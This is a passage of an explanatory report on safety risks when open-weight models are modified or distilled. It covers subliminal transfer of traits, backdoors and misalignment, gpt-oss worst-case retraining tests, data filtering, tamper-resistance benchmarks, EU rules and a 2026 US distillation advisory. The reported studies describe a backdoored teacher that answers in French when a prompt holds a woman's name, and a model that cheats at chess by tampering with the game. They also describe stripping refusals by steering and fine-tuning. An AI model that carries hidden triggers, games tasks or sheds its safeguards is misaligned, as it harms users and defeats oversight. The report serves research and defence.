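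The student starts at zero and learns only from the score for 7. Training raises that score to 0.5 by changing a twice as much as b, which gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The student's owl score is now 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, half the teacher's, although the student never trained on a question about animals. The theorem's product is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is positive.

Now suppose another company's model calculates its score for 7 as 2a − b. Training this student to match the same 0.5 gives a = 0.2 and b = −0.1, which lowers its owl score to −0.1 and so slightly weakens its preference for owls. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so even two models of identical design can differ in this way if they started from different random weights.

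The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over a full training run. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

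The student's steps pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But 78% of the steps pointed that way, and their small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### Transfer between unlike models

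*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes Cloud and colleagues' finding that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the number lists had contained a coded reference to owls, any capable model might have learned from it. The failed transfer implies that the signal depends on how one particular model connects numbers with animals. A human reader, or a filter built on a different model, would then have little chance of finding it.

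In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced this connection inside the models. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The direction was also specific to the model. Adding it to Qwen made Qwen better at predicting its own number lists, but adding the corresponding direction to OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

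Later work shows that the barrier is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small student models on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparable control.

| Teacher and student (Pythia unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
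| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of cross-family students above every control, so the effect between families is real. But it is weak, and the models are small, mostly with 160 million parameters. Traits can pass without a shared starting point, but having one makes a very large difference.

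Traits may also pass through ordinary prose by a second route. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, passed between model families through answers to everyday instructions, even after a judge model that had been told which preference to look for removed every answer it flagged as suspicious. Follow-up studies attribute this transfer to faint traces of the preference in the meaning of the text, so a better filter might have helped.

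Given these results, any subliminal transfer from R1 to its Qwen and Llama students was probably weak, because they did not share R1's starting weights. The risk is greater for a company that uses one Qwen derivative to generate training data for another, because the two may share a base. With so many Qwen derivatives available, a modifier could easily do this without checking.

### How much a compromised teacher passes on

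Animal preferences are convenient to measure but harmless. König, Kazmi and colleagues (June 2026) measured something closer to a safety failure in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher model's refusals by subtracting from its internal activity, at several strengths, the direction associated with refusing. At each strength, the teacher answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the answers. They then gave the teachers and students 100 harmful requests.

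| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher: unsafe answers | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher: unsafe answers | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues summarise each result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's rate) / (teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's rate).

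For Qwen at the greatest strength, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the damage. Qwen's ratio rose steadily from 0.32 at a strength of 0.10. Llama's stayed near zero until the teacher was badly compromised, then jumped to 0.25. A modifier therefore can't assume that a slightly faulty teacher is safe to learn from, because the share of damage passed on depends on the model.

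In the control students, harmless training alone added only one or two points, although it had eroded refusals in some earlier experiments. The teacher's condition must account for most of the rest. The transfer may not have been wholly invisible, because a teacher that can't refuse may also answer harmless questions in a more compliant tone. The researchers did not test whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would have had a similar effect, and they used only one judge model and one size of adapter.

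Askin and colleagues provide evidence from misaligned teachers. Their Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' filtered answers to general prompts did so 57.6% of the time. The filter was a language model with stricter standards than the final test, but it may have missed some subtly bad advice. Answers to mathematics problems are much less likely to contain such advice, and students trained on those still gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time.

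Another experiment used a method in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores each word. The teacher's misconduct still passed to the student, more strongly than through ordinary fine-tuning on general prompts. Deleting the student's misaligned attempts before each update removed 15% to 20% of the text and made no difference to the result. With this method, a modifier has no teacher-written data to inspect.

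### Skills and hidden triggers

Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, tested whether more complicated traits could also pass. They taught a Qwen teacher to count letters accurately and trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they changed which weights the adapters could affect. A control student scored 26.6%.

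The researchers then gave a teacher a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names or no name. In a third experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students.

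These last two students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which is more than customers of a closed model usually get. The letter-counting student needed only text. The backdoor is still the most troubling result for anyone who relies on testing, because a tester who didn't try women's names would have found nothing wrong.

### The case that the effect is narrow

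Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with Qwen's standard system prompt, which it had seen in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

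Feng and colleagues have since answered part of this argument. They found that full training also passed on the preference strongly when it used 500,000 different number lists. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every adapter size, and the pattern they reported changed when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size. The need for more data is only limited reassurance, because DeepSeek used even more examples to train R1's students.

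Most experiments also use a teacher with an artificially strong trait and a student with the same starting weights. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for some animals, including frogs and giraffes, did not transfer at all. Real datasets mix many subjects and often several teachers, which probably weakens the signal. However, Askin and colleagues cite one case closer to industrial practice, in which filtering episodes of cheating out of a production training process didn't remove the later misconduct. On present evidence, severe accidental transfer between unrelated models seems unlikely, but transfer between closely related models is plausible enough to test for.

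### Preventing the transfer

The most thoroughly tested defence is liminal training, which Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose. It adds a penalty to the normal training objective whenever the student's output probabilities move away from the original model's:

total loss = task loss + λ(t) × distance from the original model.

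The weight λ(t) stays at its highest for the first pass through the data and then falls to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by an average of 0.2 points instead of 3.0. When the models were trained on mathematical reasoning, it rose by 0.9 points instead of 3.3, while the gain in mathematics was almost unchanged (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the student's layers worked less reliably.

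The defence doesn't always work. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties for moving away from the original model made subliminal learning stronger. When they penalised large weights in a large adapter, it strongly acquired the cat preference from 10,000 lists, though it had barely done so without the penalty. So a modifier can't assume that gentler training is safer.

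Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested a more targeted defence that reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. It restrains movement along the direction of a particular trait, so the modifier has to identify that trait first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method that doesn't require identifying the trait. However, this method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it might miss a backdoor, and the experiments used only one model.

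### What a careful modifier would still have to do

Suppose Brack, the modifier in the homework-app example, wants more tutoring data. It has another company's derivative of Aldine's model write 50,000 worked algebra answers, then deletes everything that isn't correct algebra. If the other company's training had damaged that derivative's refusals, some of the damage could pass to Brack's model despite this careful filtering, because both models started from Aldine's weights.

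Brack would still have to test the finished student against Aldine's original, and should test for more than the faults it already suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's preference for things similar to the teacher's favourite also rises, so a narrow test could miss part of the change. Testing the teacher first would be cheaper still, since Brack could reject a bad teacher before paying for the data.

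Brack should also record which teacher it used, the teacher's version and base model, and any model that only scored or selected the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals by choosing which random numbers to leave out of training. No teacher had written those numbers, so a record of which model wrote the data would not have helped.

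Such a record takes almost no effort to create when the company makes the model, but is hard to reconstruct later because the tests for identifying a student's teacher are weak. It is most useful for faults that testing misses. If someone discovered a hidden trigger in the algebra-writing model a year later, Corvo would know to try the same trigger on the Brack model it hosts.

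## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing before release for what others may change

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI could not withdraw or correct them once people had downloaded the weights, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it to do harm.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In OpenAI's account of its tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe only the model as released, and that a determined attacker will change it.

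### The worst-case versions

OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and kept both private. It assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. Refusals therefore gave almost no protection against such an attacker, and safety depended on what the model knew and could do.

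OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger threshold in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see whether releasing it would give attackers much that they didn't already have.

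The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests. The expert scores come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Biology version against experts | Biology version against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two | One point above |
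| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

The cybersecurity version scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and ineffective use of tools, which extra training on hacking did little to fix.

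OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's score. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with those already available. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open-weight models could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking decisive.

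### What the outside reviewers objected to

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it corrected a version of the ProtocolQA benchmark that had overestimated performance.

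OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts at each task in every test and use the best one, which OpenAI expected to add little. The second was to drop the ProtocolQA test from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in most of its tests, so the result would reveal little about real attacks.

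METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. They disagreed mainly about what would have counted as High. METR wanted clear criteria, partly because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, so the judgement depended heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold.

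METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

A footnote in METR's account matters most for companies that build on other companies' models. OpenAI's testing didn't cover a case in which, for example, a biology start-up did major retraining on gpt-oss and then released its own weights for others to develop further. It also didn't cover a project on the scale of Composer 2, for which Cursor used more compute than Moonshot had used on the base model. OpenAI assumed an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, but a company with that much compute could have.

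### Open-weight releases in 2026

There is little public evidence that the developers of 2026's popular open-weight models ran similar tests before release, though some may have done so privately. Most of what is known comes from outsiders who tested the finished models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Zhipu's newest model. Their results show that the models' refusals were weak, but do not show how much a retrained version could help with a biological attack or cyberattack.

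The missing tests matter more as the models spread. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, published in September 2026, Hall reported that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August were Chinese and open-weight. Hall also describes a case of refusals hindering defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A low refusal rate is therefore not enough to condemn a release, and a developer needs to know what the model adds to an attacker's abilities.

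People can also enhance a model after release without retraining it. Researchers whom Hall interviewed stressed the software around the model, which can give a chatbot access to files or let it run code. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software of this kind and warn that better tools might have raised their scores. A developer can't test with tools nobody has built yet, so even a careful worst-case result becomes less reliable with time.

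### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to build safeguards that survive modification. One way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that it has little to reveal if someone removes its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses. A program searched every document for a list of telltale terms. The stricter filter removed any document with two or more of them, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder filter passed suspicious documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones and reduced the share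 removed in that phase to about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the main model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version that scores each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

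The filtered models then held up well against fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. The harmless case is more relevant to a company like Brack, which has no interest in biology and wants to train on its tutoring data without undoing Aldine's work.

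Even in this study, a filtered model could answer dangerous questions if a person or a search tool supplied the relevant text. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the study can't show what an attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could do.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction, and found that the halving had no clear effect on biology scores. But a model can learn a fact from half as many documents, so this doesn't test the effect of removing them all. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested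 removal in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models on viruses and left their other abilities intact, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more resources to restore.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute and models of up to about one billion parameters. In simplified form, ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the model's prediction error L on the text that passed the filter:

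θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text),

where η is the size of the step and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one in the opposite direction on medical text that the filter had removed:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text).

The multiplier c, which was 3 or 5, made the suppression steps larger. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed, so it may work even better in larger models. General abilities declined little, though knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined somewhat.

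The 0.10 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and tested whether they could answer questions. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pre-training text, and anyone with a modest collection of medical papers could supply that much. On present evidence, filtering and suppression protect well against modifiers who have no interest in the missing subject, but only delay modifiers who are interested in it.

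Filtering is also useless against some ordinary harms. In the homework-app example, the pupil asked which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. A developer who removed every document on that subject would remove the safety warnings too.

### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. A typical method simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack does less damage. The developer hopes real attacks will then fail too.

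The methods have done badly when other people test them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. The researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

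The best-known defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. However, the defended model's accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18% even before anyone tampered with it, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR. Few developers would release a model that damaged. Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

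The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the training to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, a defence tuned for those conditions cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence reduced the average damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Methods that can't stop a determined attacker might therefore still help with the accidental loss of refusals seen in the distillation experiments. That would be very useful to companies like Brack, but developers should advertise these methods only as protection against accidents.

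### When the EU's code lets a company reuse earlier tests

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to avoid the waste of repeating every test on every derivative. It lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Whether a company that modifies a model counts as a provider is a separate legal question.

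The company first needs a "safe reference model", and it must make the case separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its risks passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others' models if the company has the weights and everything else it would need to do the full assessment itself.
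3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then resemble the reference. The company must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way, and the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as in its safeguards, that the company could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk. If the company lacks information about the reference model, it must allow a wider safety margin.

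A company that meets these conditions can skip the outside evaluation the code otherwise requires. It also doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model for later testing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety reports either. It must still explain to the AI Office why the comparison with the reference model is justified. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

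These rules are strict in some places and lenient in others when applied to the earlier cases. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, so Cursor could have used it as a reference only if Moonshot had completed a full assessment and sent the AI Office a report. Cursor would also have needed much more than the downloaded weights. Composer 2 scored far higher than K2.5 on Cursor's coding benchmark, so it would be hard to argue that the risk of cyberattacks had not grown, though the argument might still work for biology.

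DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, seems to meet the first condition simply because it came out in January 2025. A model's age is poor evidence of its safety, so the other two conditions would have to exclude it if its risks were unacceptable.

The phrase "known differences" could also benefit companies that modify a model and never test its refusals, since they won't know that the refusals have weakened. The code partly prevents this by applying a standard of what a company could reasonably foresee. Given the experiments on harmless fine-tuning, a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen weaker refusals. Requiring the same refusal tests on the original and modified models would be simpler.

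For models that need a full assessment, the code calls for roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. The tests must match the skills of likely attackers.

### How company frameworks count later changes

Under the code, companies should also leave a safety margin in case a model's capabilities improve after the assessment. Their safety frameworks could specify the size of that margin and whose modifications it covers. OpenAI accepts in its model card that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify it. But the company chose one hypothetical attacker for its tests and compared the results with thresholds that it keeps private.

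Frameworks in general are too vague to settle such questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many avoided firm commitments with phrases like "may consider". The study scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better than its framework.

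Several frameworks also judge risk relative to what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar danger in a series of slightly riskier open-weight releases.

### Does evaluation transfer to derivatives?

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model "does not transfer" to its derivatives. They use this to argue against releasing the weights of the most capable models at all. Their paper contains no new experiments and relies on earlier work showing that people can remove a model's refusals cheaply, in one case for under $200.

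The claim is right about refusals. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them, and *TamperBench* found no model whose refusals reliably survived a deliberate attack. If a modifier quotes the original model's refusal rate for its own derivative, that rate may no longer be accurate.

But the claim is too broad for other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's worst-case tests were designed to assess derivatives. If its best efforts left gpt-oss mostly below o3, a less skilled company with a smaller budget and similar tools would probably not have done better. That conclusion applies to many derivatives, though not to those made with much more training or with later and better methods. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did not regain the missing knowledge after unrelated fine-tuning. Toh and Jain themselves want regulators to ask whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, and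 call this the test that matters for open weights. That test would be pointless if no evaluation could provide evidence about derivatives.

An upstream developer could make its evidence much easier to reuse by publishing the conditions under which it holds. Suppose Aldine reported that its model stayed below a stated danger level after a million dollars' worth of hostile retraining, and listed the subjects and tools it had tested. Brack's tutoring data and small budget would fall well within those conditions, so Brack could reasonably rely on the result for biological weapons. It would still have to rerun Aldine's refusal tests on its own model. If Brack later trained the model on a large set of purchased chemistry papers, it would need new tests of what the model could do.

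## Distillation without permission: the US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused six Chinese companies of training AI models on the answers of American models without permission. Moonshot, by contrast, said it had authorised Cursor's use of Kimi to build Composer 2. When a developer has not agreed to its model being used this way, it is much less obvious what it owes to the people who use the new model.

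### What the agencies alleged

According to the agencies, the six companies had collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the queries. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to the evasion of the American companies' terms. They call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop their models.

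| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies say the answers were for |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Coding and customer service in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and reasoning in M2 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Kimi K2 and K3, including coding and mathematics |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Training data for V3 and R1 |
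| StepFun | No figure | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | No figure | Step-by-step reasoning |

The counts cover only Claude and come from two disclosures by Anthropic, which the American think tank SCSP brings together in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP warns that these are a company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

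Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of V3 and R1, and say DeepSeek collected the teachers' outputs between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and neither American model came out before August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, in which case the collection must have continued past mid-2025. Their list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so Moonshot could have distilled it without deceiving anybody. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to show which models were distilled from which.

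The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

The agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other developers and with the platforms that resell their models.

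### From Anthropic's accusation to Kimi K3

In February, Anthropic had already attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. They also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

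Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. Unlike the statistical tests in the Pangu dispute, this evidence can show who collected the answers, but not how much a finished model learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. That is enough to teach a model something useful, but it hardly shows that Claude was central to DeepSeek's work.

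The American government took up the accusation on 23 April, when a White House memo described industrial-scale distillation campaigns by companies mainly based in China. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In June, Anthropic added Alibaba to the companies it had accused, citing activity between 22 April and 5 June.

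The dispute sharpened in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (quoted in Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). If Bessent meant statistical watermarks, these would be good evidence of distillation, because experiments show they can pass from one model's text to another model trained on it. He may have meant something looser, such as a model introducing itself as Claude, which it could also have learned from text on the public web.

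The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said the company had probably trained its models on restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

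### How China and others replied

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). American companies do build on Chinese models, but retraining published weights under a licence, as Cursor did, is different from the distillation without permission that the Americans were complaining about.

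Chinese officials were less combative in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment. This account comes from an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. The official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

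The second view fits the public evidence better. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. In a chart reproduced by SCSP that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. If distillation were the main reason Chinese models caught up, the gap should have kept shrinking in 2025, when, according to the agencies, more companies were distilling. But American models may have improved faster that year, and SCSP cautions that benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

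### What the terms of use forbid

Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission.

Such terms bind only those who accept them. A laboratory that opens an account under a false name has still accepted the terms and broken them. If it buys answers from a reseller, the reseller has broken its agreement, but the laboratory may never have made one. A team that trains on Claude's answers that someone else has put online may not have made one either. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. If a company in a third country now trained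 on those examples, OpenAI would probably have no contract to enforce against it.

The terms are also a poor safety rule, since they depend on whether the new product competes with the developer's. A company needs permission to distil Claude into a rival chatbot, even if it tests the chatbot thoroughly, but may not need it to make a narrow, non-competing tool that it never tests. It is awkward, too, for American developers to complain about the use of their text. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without consent.

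### Whether the students lose the safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its announcement doesn't report tests of any distilled model, so the argument depends on how distillation works and on other people's experiments.

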